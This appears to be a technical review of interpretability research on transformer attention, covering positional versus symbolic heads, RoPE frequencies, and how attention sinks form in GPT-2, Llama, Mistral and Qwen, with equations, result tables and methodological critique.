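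A head can be positional and symbolic at the same time only if its attention is uniform. To state this precisely, draw $j$ and $k$ independently at random from the earlier positions and define the average squared effect of replacing a word and of moving one:

$$D_{\text{pos}} = \mathbb{E}\big[(s(k,j) - s(j,j))^2\big], \qquad D_{\text{sym}} = \mathbb{E}\big[(s(j,k) - s(j,j))^2\big]$$

Urrutia and colleagues prove that

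$$\text{Var}\big(s(j,j)\big) \le D_{\text{pos}} + D_{\text{sym}}$$

The proof splits the difference between two ordinary scores into two steps:

$$s(j,j) - s(k,k) = \big[s(j,j) - s(k,j)\big] + \big[s(k,j) - s(k,k)\big]$$

The first bracket is the effect of replacing a word, and the second is the effect of moving one. The average square of the left side is twice the variance, and since $(x+y)^2 \le 2x^2 + 2y^2$, the average square of the right side is at most $2D_{\text{pos}} + 2D_{\text{sym}}$. If neither replacing nor moving a word has any effect, the variance is zero and all earlier tokens get the same weight. The theorem leaves out the attending token's score for itself, so such a head could still give most of its attention to its own position.

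### Four words and one swap

Testing every reordering of a long text is impossible, so Urrutia and colleagues swap two blocks of text at a time. Let $v = (d_a, d_b)$ be the average attention weights on the two blocks before the swap and $v' = (d'_a, d'_b)$ the weights at the same two places afterwards. The scores for one swap are the cosines of two angles:

$$\text{positional} = \cos(v', v), \qquad \text{symbolic} = \cos\big(v', (d_b, d_a)\big)$$

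A head's overall scores are weighted averages over many swaps, in which swaps between blocks with very different attention count for more.

Suppose the text is "red blue green grey", followed by a token whose attention we measure, leaving out its attention to itself. Three heads give "grey" a score of 3 and the other words 0, but for different reasons. One responds to the fourth position and one to the word "grey". The third adds 1.5 for the position and 1.5 for the word. A fourth head gives all words the same score. Now swap "blue" and "grey":

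| What sets the score | Weights before | Weights after | Positional score | Symbolic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 4%, 4%, 4%, 87% | 4%, 4%, 4%, 87% | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Word | 4%, 4%, 4%, 87% | 4%, 87%, 4%, 4% | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Both equally | 4%, 4%, 4%, 87% | 9%, 41%, 9%, 41% | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Neither | 25% each | 25% each | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The original scores of 0, 0, 0 and 3 have a variance of 1.69. For the head that uses both cues, $D_{\text{pos}}$ and $D_{\text{sym}}$ are each 0.84, so their sum equals the variance and the bound can't be improved.

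A head can also have fairly high values on both scores without attending uniformly. This one gave 87% of its attention to one word before the swap. Both scores can reach 1 only if the two blocks started with equal weights.

### Results in five models

Urrutia and colleagues wrote a prompt with 256 sentences such as "Alice likes the color Red", followed by a question about one person's favourite colour. They treated each sentence as a block and swapped blocks among nine evenly spaced positions. They mainly studied the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, which has 26 layers of eight heads each. They repeated the analysis on two Llama 3.2 models and two Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters.

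In Gemma 2, heads in early layers tended to have high positional scores, and those in late layers tended to have high symbolic scores. The two scores were negatively correlated across heads. The cosine formulas already force a trade-off on any head that attends much more to one block than to another, so the correlation is weak support for Urrutia and colleagues' theorem, though they present it as strong empirical support. In all four Llama and Qwen2 models, symbolic behaviour predominated when the question was about the first sentence.

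They also scored each rotary pair separately, as if it were a head with its own softmax. Slow pairs behaved symbolically and moderately fast pairs behaved positionally, in line with the norm profiles of selected heads in Gemma 7B. One head can show both behaviors. Head 0 of layer 12 has most of its key norm in slow pairs and some in intermediate ones, and it scores fairly high on both measures.

In some heads, the fastest pairs scored high on both measures, which Urrutia and colleagues interpret as uniform attention. The block size could account for part of these high scores. Each sentence is about six tokens long, roughly one full turn of the fastest pair, so averaging over a sentence removes most of the variation from that pair. Small norms would have a similar effect.

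### First-token sinks and previous-token heads

The block-swap scores can mislabel a head that mostly attends to the first token. In these prompts, the first token and the instructions come before the 256 sentences and never move, so the swapped blocks receive only attention that doesn't go to the sink.

Suppose a head gives the first token 96% of its attention and each of four later words 1%. Swapping any of the four words leaves their weights equal, so the head scores 1.00 on both measures, like a head with uniform attention. If the four weights differ slightly, the head can get either label from just 4% of its attention, because a cosine depends on the ratio of two weights, not their size.

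The formal definitions avoid this problem because they also permute the first token. Swapping that token with one of the four words would give a positional score of 1.00 and a symbolic score of 0.02 if the sink stayed at the first position, and the reverse if the sink moved with the token. It would be useful to report the scores Urrutia and colleagues computed alongside the share of each head's attention that falls on the swapped blocks.

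The same problem affects previous-token heads. The prompt ends with the start of an answer, "Alice likes the color", and the scores measure attention from the last token, "color". The token before it, "the", also lies outside the swapped blocks. A near-perfect previous-token head would therefore be classified by the small share of its attention that goes to other tokens.

### One label per head

A label can change with the prompt. In Gemma 2, symbolic behaviour was dominant when the question was about the first sentence. As Urrutia and colleagues moved the question towards the last sentence, the balance between the two scores gradually reversed, even though the model and type of task stayed the same.

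Closeness to the question may explain this. The first sentence is far from the question, so a head probably attends to it because its content matches. The last sentence matches and is also nearby. After a swap, the match moves away but attention to nearby text stays where it was, which raises the positional score. Urrutia and colleagues do not test this explanation.

Other work also suggests that a head's role depends on context. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) cites a study by Nam and colleagues in which a head's effect on the model's output could vary with context. But some positional heads are more stable, including most of the fixed-offset heads that Cheng and colleagues tested on random tokens. Labeling a head therefore requires testing it on a range of prompts, and for many heads two scores, reported with their spread, would be more accurate than a single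 label.

### Restricting the frequencies

The frequencies a trained head uses aren't necessarily the ones it needs. To test which ones are needed, Urrutia and colleagues trained small transformers with one layer, one head and a single rotary frequency on two tasks with 32 tokens of context and one query token.

In the index task, the query is a number and the answer is the token at that position. A symbolic head can't solve this because its output stays the same when two earlier tokens swap places, but the correct answer may change. In the retrieval task, the query is a symbol and the answer is the number paired with it earlier in the text. A positional head can't solve this because it keeps attending to the same position when the pair moves. The proof for the retrieval task applies only to heads without a feed-forward layer, since a sufficiently complex feed-forward layer can get around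 this limitation.

For the index task, they use much the same construction as Barbero and colleagues' previous-token head, except that the query's rotation depends on the requested position $j$. The score at position $i$ is then

$$s_i = \cos\big(\theta\,(j - i)\big)$$

where $\theta$ is the rotary frequency. If $\theta$ is too small, neighbouring positions have almost the same score, and if it exceeds $2\pi/n$, a second position may score just as high. For retrieval, the best choice is $\theta = 0$, which turns the head into a NoPE head.

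The trained models behaved accordingly when Urrutia and colleagues tried ten frequencies, from zero to one full turn over the whole sequence (about 0.19 radians per token). Models with the lowest frequencies did poorly on the index task, and models with the highest did poorly on retrieval. The available frequency therefore limits what a single head can learn. Removing the same frequencies from a trained Gemma 2 might have a different effect, because each of its heads has 128 pairs and later layers can compensate.

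A third task combined the two. The query symbol occurred at least twice, and the model had to return the number paired with its last occurrence. No single frequency was enough, but a head with one pair fixed at zero frequency and another that rotated slowly could use the first to match the symbol and the second to favour later occurrences.

When the frequency was too low for the index task, accuracy was worst for answers in the middle of the text. A target in the middle has close competitors on both sides, rather than on only one as at either end. With 32 positions, unit-length vectors and $\theta = \pi/32$, the formula gives a target at either end about 6.5% of the attention and one in the middle about 4.3%. When the frequency was too high for the retrieval task, accuracy was best in the middle.

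### Counting back and looking up

*Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues, 2026) tracked the two scores through the training of a 12-layer RoPE transformer with one head per layer, using sequences of 17 tokens.

In their number task, the last token is the number of places to go back. The token there may be another number, which gives the next distance to go back, and the chain ends at a letter after one to four steps. In the letter task, each step instead leads to the earlier pair that begins with a given letter.

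Both scores started high in every layer because untrained heads have nearly uniform attention. As the model learned, heads became "pure", with one score high and the other low. Accuracy reached its maximum only after this happened. The number task produced both positional and symbolic heads, while the letter task produced only symbolic ones.

The positional heads in the number task attend at an offset that depends on the number at the attending token, so they are not previous-token heads. The content of the earlier tokens does not affect which one they attend to. The main frequency in the first four layers was between 0.87 and 1 radian per token, while in the last seven it was about 0.005. In the letter task, no layer's main frequency was above 0.09.

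The model learned the number task one step at a time, starting with chains of length one, because each further step needs another positional head in a later layer. It learned all chain lengths in the letter task at almost the same time, when a symbolic head formed in the final layer. These explanations are based on timing and on attention patterns in correctly solved examples, not on experiments that removed the heads.

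Urrutia and colleagues then derived how well each mechanism should cope with longer texts. Their measure is the gap between the highest and second-highest attention score. For idealised heads with one frequency $\theta$ and unit-length vectors, they give the bounds

$$\text{gap}_{\text{number}} \le \min\left\{1 - \cos\theta,\; \frac{2\pi^2}{n^2}\right\}, \qquad \text{gap}_{\text{letter}} \le 1 - \cos(\omega - n\theta)$$

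where $\omega$ is a full turn divided by the number of letters. The term $2\pi^2/n^2$ reflects the same near-matches as the ghost lines of Qwen3-8B. With eight letters and $\theta = 0.0027$ for the letter head, going from 16 to 100 tokens lowers the bound from 0.077 to 0.002 for the number task, but only from 0.26 to 0.13 for the letter task.

The trained models differed in the same direction. On the letter task, accuracy stayed above 90% up to 850 tokens, while the number model barely generalised beyond its training length. However, the formula is not an accurate forecast, since with these values the letter bound reaches zero at about 291 tokens, far short of the 850 the model handled. The formula describes only one rotary pair, while each head in the trained model has many.

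They also gave one-step versions of both tasks to three commercial models, with reasoning switched off. The table shows the share of correct answers by the length of the text:

| Model and task | 16 tokens | 32 tokens | 100 tokens | 300 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4, number | 87% | 45% | 8% | 6% |
| GPT 5.4, letter | 98% | 99% | 85% | 40% |
| GPT 5.5, number | 56% | 23% | 7% | 4% |
| GPT 5.5, letter | 95% | 96% | 66% | 50% |
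| Claude Sonnet 3.7, number | 34% | 15% | 6% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, letter | 89% | 88% | 86% | 80% |

The difference is large, but it is weak evidence about attention heads, which outsiders can't inspect in these models. Longer text also makes the number task harder in another way, because the model has to count back further. Selection may also have widened the gap, because Urrutia and colleagues kept only models with at least 85% accuracy on the letter task at 16 tokens and set no such requirement for the number task.

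## GPT-2: a first-token sink made from the first positional embedding

A head that gives most of its attention to the first token may be responding to the word there or to its position. Ran-Milo and colleagues changed the two separately at the input of GPT-2 small and found that the model's attention sink depends on the first position vector and hardly at all on the word. They also traced most of the path from that vector to the attention weights. The path runs through the first feed-forward layer and three coordinates of the residual stream.

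### Four terms in the score

GPT-2 adds a learned bias vector to every query and key, which the earlier score formulas left out. With biases, $q_i = W_Q x_i + b_Q$ and $k_j = W_K x_j + b_K$. Here $x$ is the residual stream after layer normalization, a step that rescales each token's vector before the head reads it. Leaving out the usual scaling, the score has four terms:

$$q_i^\top k_j = (W_Q x_i)^\top W_K x_j + (W_Q x_i)^\top b_K + b_Q^\top W_K x_j + b_Q^\top b_K$$

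The second and fourth terms don't depend on the attended token $j$, so the softmax cancels them and the key bias has no effect on attention. *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*, by Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023), proves this, and GPT-2 small reached the same loss when they trained it without key biases. *Multi-Head Attention* (2020) had already drawn the same conclusion from the formula.

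The first term compares the two tokens. The third contains nothing about the attending token:

$$\Delta_j = b_Q^\top W_K x_j$$

On the attention grid, $\Delta_j$ raises or lowers all the scores in column $j$ by the same amount, so a large $\Delta_1$ produces the bright vertical stripe of a sink. If the other 39 tokens in a 40-token text all have the same score, the first token needs a scaled score only about 3.9 higher to get 56% of the last token's attention, roughly the average share for GPT-2 small.

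Ran-Milo and colleagues computed $\Delta_j$ for every head in layers 4 to 11, counting from one. This range leaves out the first three of the twelve layers and the last, where sinks are weaker. The values for the first position were much higher than those for all other positions and clearly separate from them.

### From a position vector to three coordinates

To follow the position vector $p_i$ through the first layer, Ran-Milo and colleagues define the effective positional encoding (EPE), where $F$ is the first feed-forward layer:

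$$\text{EPE}_i = p_i + F(p_i)$$

This treats the position vector as if it passed through the feed-forward layer alone. The real layer receives the word and the position together, and because it is nonlinear, their effects don't simply add up. To check the approximation, Ran-Milo and colleagues compared it with the difference that the position vector makes to a real word with embedding $e_i$:

$$N_i = \big[e_i + p_i + F(e_i + p_i)\big] - \big[e_i + F(e_i)\big]$$

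The median cosine similarity between $\text{EPE}_i$ and $N_i$ was above 0.82 at every position and above 0.99 at the first, but this comparison also leaves out the first layer's attention and normalization. With the complete first layer, the median at the first position was 0.76, which is a fairer estimate of how well the EPE describes the signal that later layers receive.

$\text{EPE}_1$ is very large at coordinates 138, 378 and 447 and close to zero at most of the other 765. Each of the three is more than 15 standard deviations from the mean. The squared distances from the mean, measured in standard deviations, sum to 768 over all 768 coordinates. These three contribute more than $3 \times 15^2 = 675$ of that, so they account for at least about 88% of the vector's variance.

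Large values at these coordinates affect attention only if later heads respond to them. Writing $\Delta_j$ as a sum over coordinates $d$ separates the token's part from the head's:

$$\Delta_j = \sum_{d} \gamma_d\, x_{j,d}, \qquad \gamma = W_K^\top b_Q$$

A coordinate contributes a lot when the token's value there and the head's weight $\gamma_d$ for it are both large. Across the heads in layers 4 to 11, the weights at the three coordinates were generally much larger in magnitude than those at other coordinates.

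Large weights with the wrong signs would reduce attention to the first token, so Ran-Milo and colleagues also compared directions. In most heads, the key component that comes from $\text{EPE}_1$ pointed in much the same direction as the query bias. For the other positions, the similarity was mostly negative. The query bias therefore raises the first position's attention score and tends to lower the scores of the rest.

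### Massive activations

The three coordinates hold what Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) called massive activations. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* loosely defines these as values above 100 in magnitude and at least about 1,000 times the median. Sun, Chen and colleagues found them in many language models, always in a few fixed coordinates and at very few tokens. In GPT-2 they occur only at the first token.

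Sun and colleagues tested what these values do in Llama 2 7B. At most four of the roughly 40,000 values they displayed at a middle layer qualify. Setting those four to zero at one layer raised the model's perplexity from 5.47 to infinity, while replacing them with their averages over other texts left it at 5.47. The model depends on the large values, but they carry no information about the particular text.

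GPT-2's first position is a good place to store such a constant because its position vector is the same in every text and the causal mask keeps the first token from receiving information from other tokens.

Layer normalization then removes most of what is left of the word. GPT-2's version subtracts the mean of a token's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. *The Curious Case of the BOS Token* (Dial, 2025) reports that coordinate 447 reaches about 3,000 at the first token in GPT-2 small. If the other 767 values were small, the standard deviation would be about $3000/\sqrt{768} \approx 108$, and dividing by it would shrink the large value to about 28 and ordinary values to a few hundredths. A later head therefore receives almost the same vector, and computes almost the same key, whatever the first word is.

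Dial also slightly changed coordinate 447 at the first token, just after normalization, and measured the effect on attention. On one short prompt, raising the coordinate increased attention to the first token for 99.9% of the pairs of head and attending token in layers 4 to 11.

Sun and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 in which every head had one extra learned key and value, separate from the text. This model performed as well as the standard one, gave most of its attention to the extra key, and developed no massive activations. It seems that GPT-2's heads need a key that gets a high attention score on any text, and that the model learns one at the first position because the standard architecture doesn't supply it.

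### Interventions on each part

Ran-Milo and colleagues tested the proposed path on 300 texts, 100 each from film reviews, mathematical word problems and computer code, all cut to 40 tokens. They measured how much attention the last 20 tokens gave the first position, averaged over all heads in layers 4 to 11. Attention spread evenly would give 0.034.

| Change to the model | Attention to the first position | Share of the original |
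|---|---|---|
| None | 0.563 | 100% |
| First word's embedding set to zero | 0.561 | 99.7% |
| First position vector replaced by the second | 0.017 | 3.0% |
| All position vectors removed | 0.099 | 17.5% |
| All feed-forward layers skipped | 0.283 | 50.3% |
| Effective encodings of positions 1 and 2 swapped | 0.035 | 6.2% |
| Raw position directions swapped | 0.557 | 99.0% |
| Query biases set to zero | 0.251 | 44.7% |
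| Key weights for the three coordinates set to zero | 0.367 | 65.2% |
| Key weights for three random coordinates set to zero | 0.563 | 100.0% |

Removing the first word's embedding changes almost nothing, so the identity of that word can't be the cause. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reports a consistent result for the larger GPT2-XL. It counts a head as having a sink if the head gives the first token more than 30% of its attention on average. On ordinary text, 77% of GPT2-XL's heads had a sink, and 62% still did when the text was a single token repeated. The RoPE models in the same test lost their sinks on the repeated text. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) also finds that GPT-2 keeps its sink on repeated tokens.

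Replacing $p_1$ with $p_2$ removes the sink, even though the causal mask and the first word are unchanged, so the mask and the first word together are not enough to produce the sink in the trained GPT-2.

The remaining attention, 0.017, is half of what uniform attention would give. This may be because the vector for the second position makes the first token's key point away from the query bias, so the replacement lowers the token's attention score as well as removing what had raised it. That could also explain why removing *all* position vectors leaves a higher value, 0.099, since no position then has this disadvantage.

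The query bias and the three large coordinates both contribute, since removing either weakens the sink. However, deleting the key weights for three random coordinates is a weak control. Nearly all of the first token's signal after normalization lies in the three large coordinates, so we would expect deleting the weights for random others to have no effect. Deleting the weights for the next largest coordinates would be a harder test.

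Skipping every feed-forward layer is the least informative intervention, because the resulting model is so unlike the trained one that its attention could change for many reasons. Ran-Milo and colleagues skipped them all because later ones process the position signal in a similar way.

### Why the two swaps differ

Both swaps in the table act on the output of the first feed-forward layer, after it has processed $p_1$, rather than on the input. So although swapping the raw position vectors there leaves the sink at 99% of its original strength, this doesn't show that they don't matter at the input.

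Let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be that output at the first two positions, and let $\hat u_1$ and $\hat u_2$ be vectors of length one in the directions to be exchanged. Ran-Milo and colleagues measure how much of $\hat u_1$ the first output contains, $\alpha = m_1^\top \hat u_1$, and then make the change

$$m_1 \leftarrow m_1 - \alpha \hat u_1 + \alpha \hat u_2, \qquad m_2 \leftarrow m_2 + \alpha \hat u_1 - \alpha \hat u_2$$

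One experiment exchanges the directions of $\text{EPE}_1$ and $\text{EPE}_2$, which moves the large values at the three coordinates from the first position to the second. The other exchanges the directions of $p_1$ and $p_2$. The large values are already in place by this stage, and exchanging the raw directions apparently leaves them there.

If we instead exchanged $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the input, the feed-forward layer would process $p_1$ at the second position, and the sink should move with it. The test that replaces $p_1$ with $p_2$ shows that the first layer makes the signal from the raw vector.

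The swap of raw directions is also an imperfectly matched control. If the feed-forward output contains little of the direction $p_1$, then $\alpha$ is small and the swap changes little. Ran-Milo and colleagues don't report $\alpha$ for either swap. Exchanging the same amount in both swaps would separate the effect of the direction from the effect of the size of the change.

The swap of effective encodings by itself is better evidence on this point. It changes only the feed-forward output, so the original $p_1$ stays in the residual stream at the first position. Attention still falls to 0.035, about the level of even attention, so the unprocessed vector can't sustain the sink. Ran-Milo and colleagues say that the sink moves to the other position, but the table's averages cover only the first position.

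This swap is also evidence about where the massive activations come from. Dial attributes the growth of coordinate 447 to the feed-forward layer of layer 2, apparently counting from zero, which would make it the model's third layer. Ran-Milo and colleagues attribute the signal to the first layer. Both could be right if the first layer makes the three coordinates stand out and the third raises them to their final size. The swap fits this explanation because it is made between the first and third layers and still removes the sink. Measuring coordinate 447 after the third layer, with and without the swap, would test the explanation directly.

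### The part of the sink that remains

With the query biases set to zero, the first position still gets 0.251 of the attention, more than seven times what it would get if attention were spread evenly. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that other components contribute, but they don't identify which ones.

One candidate is the first term of the score. It depends on the attending token, but it can act like a bias if all attending tokens have something in common. Dial found that the residual streams at different positions in GPT-2 small have cosine similarities above 0.5. The product $W_Q x_i$ could therefore contain a large constant part that raises the first token's score, just as $b_Q$ does. From layer 4 onwards, nearly all queries do have a positive product with the key weights for coordinate 447. But these queries include $b_Q$, so this doesn't show how much of the match would remain without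 it.

A different explanation may apply when the key weights for the three coordinates are zero. The first token's key then contains little apart from the key bias, which cancels, so its remaining score is close to zero. That is still the highest score if the other tokens' scores are negative. This is plausible because Dial found that the keys of later tokens mostly point away from the direction queries tend to point in. Setting both the query biases and these key weights to zero would help distinguish the explanations, but the experiments change only one at a time.

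All the interventions were done on one small, already trained model, so they don't show how the path forms during training or whether larger GPT-2 models use the same one. The texts are also short, although Ran-Milo and colleagues report similar results at other lengths. They measured attention and not prediction quality, so the experiments explain how GPT-2 produces its sink but not whether the sink is useful or why.

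### One circuit or several

Other models have sinks without the parts that GPT-2 uses. Many have no query biases. Gu and colleagues found sinks in small models trained with each of six positional schemes, including one with no positional encoding. Ran-Milo and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Hong and Lee as evidence of sinks in transformers without feed-forward layers, and infer that no single circuit explains sinks in all models.

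The inference holds for the exact path in GPT-2, because a model without position vectors can't make its sink from the first one. But the inference doesn't rule out a shared mechanism that different models build from different parts.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes such a mechanism for models that normalize the residual stream before each attention and feed-forward block. A few early feed-forward layers give certain tokens massive activations. Normalization then maps these tokens to nearly the same sparse vector, and heads whose queries match the resulting key develop a sink. GPT-2 fits this description, since $p_1$ triggers the massive activations and the query bias helps queries match the key. Ran-Milo and colleagues suggest that in models without query biases, a constant part of $W_Q x_i$ could have the same effect.

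In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) also trace massive activations to an early, specific cause, a single input coordinate of one feed-forward layer that controls whether a token develops them. The coordinate differs between models but is fixed within each one.

However, sinks may not need massive activations. Dial trained a variant of GPT-2 that overwrites the first token's residual stream after each feed-forward layer with a learned vector. Activations at the first token stayed between −3 and 3, but the token still received substantial attention. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that two changes to small models cut massive activations by 50% and 60% without reducing the sink. Dial's learned vectors were still sparse, so normalization could give the heads much the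 same input as in ordinary GPT-2. If these models share a mechanism, it is more likely to be a nearly constant key that most queries match than a particular activation size.

Attention sinks depend on the model and its training, so Ran-Milo and colleagues' suggestion that sinks reflect a structural computational necessity is too strong without some conditions on both. Gu and colleagues trained two models with a billion parameters, one with softmax attention and one with sigmoid attention, whose weights need not sum to one. Sinks appeared in 45% of the softmax model's heads and about 2% of the sigmoid model's, while the losses were similar, at 3.07 and 3.10. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* reports that in its small models, the first token received 31.6% of the attention after training to predict every token, but only 4.9% after training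 to answer just the final question. The models recalled information equally well either way.

Deleting query biases won't remove the sink in every model. Some models have no query biases, and a model trained without them may learn another way to make the same key. Supplying a substitute key is more general, but not every substitute works. In Sun and colleagues' experiments on GPT-2, a learned key and value prevented massive activations, but a key and value fixed at zero did not.

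## Llama, Mistral and Qwen: whether the sink follows the position or the token

GPT-2 makes its attention sink from the vector it adds at the first position. Meta's Llama, Mistral AI's Mistral 7B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 use RoPE, so they have no such vector, and RoPE's rotations don't single out the first token either. Some heads in all three models still give most of their attention to the first token.

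Two other signals could mark that token. Llama and Mistral normally start every text with a BOS token, and a model could detect its embedding at any position. The causal mask also treats the first position differently from the rest, whichever token is there. In ordinary use both signals mark the same token, so experimenters have to move, replace or remove BOS to separate their effects. The studies of these models count positions and layers from zero, so position 0 is the first token.

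### A closed path at position 0

Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, start from the fact that the first token can attend only to itself, so queries and keys make no difference to its update. With normalization left out, layer $\ell$ updates its residual stream as follows, where $h$ runs over the heads and $F_\ell$ is the feed-forward layer:

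$$y = x_0^{(\ell)} + \sum_h W_O^h W_V^h\, x_0^{(\ell)}, \qquad x_0^{(\ell+1)} = y + F_\ell(y)$$

These equations include no other token, so the first token's vector at every layer is a fixed function of its embedding. If that token is always BOS, the vector is the same in every text. A later head can learn queries that match it.

Ruscio and colleagues found no variation in this vector across eight prompts in Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. The architecture guarantees that result, so it isn't separate evidence. The vector's length is more informative. In Llama it grows from 1.1 at the input to about 594 by layer 5, where it is about 14 times as long as a typical vector in the middle of the text.

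Qwen2.5 has no BOS token, so position 0 holds whatever token comes first in the text. In Qwen2.5-3B, head 10 of layer 5 gives position 0 all its attention, and the identity of the first token explains 91% of the variation along the main direction of the head's output. Ruscio and colleagues conclude that such heads pass on the identity of the sink token. This is almost unavoidable, because all the attention goes to a vector that depends only on that token.

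The closed path explains why the vector is constant when BOS comes first, but not whether the model detects that vector by its token or its position.

### Moving and replacing BOS

Ruscio and colleagues moved BOS to position 8 in one set of texts. In another, they replaced it at position 0 with a random uncommon token. For each position, they averaged the attention it received from itself and all later tokens, and took the highest value among the heads.

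| Model | Text | Position measured | Attention in the best head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | BOS at position 8 | 8 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | BOS at position 8 | 0 | 0.59 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Random token at position 0 | 0 | below 0.05 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | BOS at position 0, as usual | 0 | 0.27 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | BOS at position 8 | 8 | 0.94 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Random token at position 0 | 0 | below 0.40 |
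| Qwen2.5-3B | Ordinary text, no BOS | 0 | 1.00 |

BOS clearly becomes an attention sink at its new position. But at position 8 it can attend to the eight tokens before it, so its vector no longer follows the closed path. The sink must therefore depend largely on the BOS embedding.

The other rows give weaker support to the conclusion that the sink belongs to a token rather than a position. In Llama, position 0 still scores 0.59 after BOS has moved. That value must come from a different head or layer than the 0.92, since no head could give both tokens that much attention. The 0.59 is also hard to reconcile with the result for a random token. When BOS moves, an ordinary word presumably takes position 0 and gets 0.59 despite competing with BOS, while a random token without that competition gets less than 0.05.

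In Mistral, the unaltered text scores only 0.27, so a value below 0.40 isn't evidence that the random token suppressed anything. In Qwen, any first token becomes the sink. Ruscio and colleagues call this a fallback for texts in which no earlier token could serve as the sink, but a positional sink would produce the same result.

### Texts without BOS

Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, left BOS out, so an ordinary word came first. They used texts of up to 64 tokens and the same 30% threshold for a sink as Gu and colleagues. In Llama-3.2-1B, 90% of heads had a sink with BOS and 79% without it.

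They report this share for all layers, for all but the first, and for all but the first two. The differences between these averages give the share in each of the first two layers:

| Model | BOS | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Yes | 64% | 100% | 92% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | No | 0% | 0% | 91% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Yes | 78% | 100% | 97% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | No | 0% | 0% | 97% |
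| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | 37% | 99% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 0% | 0% | 95% |

Llama therefore uses both the token and its position, at different depths. Heads in layer 0 receive the raw embeddings, which identify BOS but don't show whether an ordinary word comes first. By layer 2 the model has identified the first word, and almost as many heads attend to it as would attend to BOS.

This conflicts with the score below 0.05 for a random first token in the same 1B model. The two results would agree if Ruscio and colleagues took that score from one of the first two layers, but their table doesn't name the layer. Their choice of uncommon tokens probably doesn't explain the conflict, because Gu and colleagues still found sinks in 90% of heads in Llama 2 7B and 91% in Llama 3 8B when every token in the sequence was random.

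In Mistral-7B-v0.3, by contrast, removing BOS cuts the share of heads with a sink at position 0 from 87% to 2%, and the share is just as low from layer 2 onwards. The 87% also casts doubt on the 0.27 in the previous table, which would mean that no head passed the 30% mark on normal text. The 0.27 came from longer texts, at 256 tokens, but the difference in length seems too small to explain the gap.

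### How the causal mask marks an ordinary word

Without BOS, the first token in Llama can become a sink only if it has a property that no later token has. Peng and colleagues find this property in the output of the first attention layer, where the first token receives only its own value vector, while every later token receives an average of several value vectors that partly cancel.

They estimate the effect by treating value vectors as vectors of length one. All of them have the same cosine $\alpha$ with a common axis, and otherwise they point in random directions. If a token gives its predecessors and itself the weights $p_i$, the expected squared length of its attention output is

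$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big\|\sum_i p_i v_i\Big\|^2 = \alpha^2 + (1-\alpha^2)\sum_i p_i^2$$

The first token has a single attention weight, equal to one, so its output has length one. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and evenly spread attention, the typical output length is 0.79 for the second token and 0.57 for the tenth. In layer 0 of Llama-3.1-8B, the average lengths are 0.87 at position 0, 0.82 at position 1 and 0.59 at position 64.

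Length can't be the whole signal, though, because the first two positions in Llama-3.2-1B have nearly equal average lengths, 1.04 and 1.03. Direction probably helps, since an average points in a different direction for each mix of words, while the first token's output is always a single value vector. The next feed-forward layers greatly amplify the difference. After two layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the vector at position 0 points in nearly the same direction whatever the first word was. Later heads receive only this direction, because normalization removes the length.

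In an experiment that Peng and colleagues cite, Li and colleagues tested the cause more directly by preventing a token in the middle of a text from attending to earlier ones. The token became a sink. Raising the variance of the token's attention output had the same effect, but scaling up its whole vector did not. A token can therefore become a sink without being BOS or standing at position 0, as long as its attention output looks like that of a token with no predecessors.

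*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Llama 2 7B distinguishes the first token from later ones unusually clearly. In the first attention layer, a token's query is nearly at right angles to its own key, so the heads attend more to other tokens than to the token itself. The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so it attends only to itself. A single neuron in the first feed-forward layer then separates first tokens perfectly from later ones, and two "sink neurons" in the next layer write very large values into the first token's residual stream.

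When Yona and colleagues set sink neurons to zero, the large values shrank. They found similar neurons in Llama 1, Llama 3 and the first version of Mistral 7B, but the behaviour of the first attention layer was specific to Llama 2.

### A text of one repeated word

If Llama recognises the first token by its undiluted attention output, the signal should disappear when all the tokens are the same. In the text "the the the the", all four tokens have the same value vector in the first layer. A weighted average of identical vectors is that same vector, whatever the weights, and RoPE changes only the weights. The first attention layer therefore produces the same output for all four tokens, and so does the feed-forward layer after it. The same argument applies to every later layer.

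Gu and colleagues prove this for RoPE, ALiBi and NoPE models, and their measurements agree. When the input was one token repeated, the share of heads with a sink fell to zero, from 92% in Llama 2 7B, 99% in Llama 3 8B and 97% in Mistral 7B. All the tokens then have massive activations, so none stands out. If the attention scores are all equal, the first of 64 tokens gets about 7% of the attention on average.

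*Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) compares positional encodings and reaches the same result. Llama 2 and BLOOM, which uses ALiBi, lose their sinks on repeated tokens, while GPT-2, whose position vectors still differ, keeps its sink. OpenAI's gpt-oss also keeps its sink, but it has learned softmax biases that act as a sink outside the text.

This test does not show that the sink in RoPE models follows the token. Repetition leaves the first token in place and removes only its contrast with the tokens after it, which these models use to detect its position. The result rules out a direct mark of position like GPT-2's position vector, but it is what we would expect if the mark came from the causal mask.

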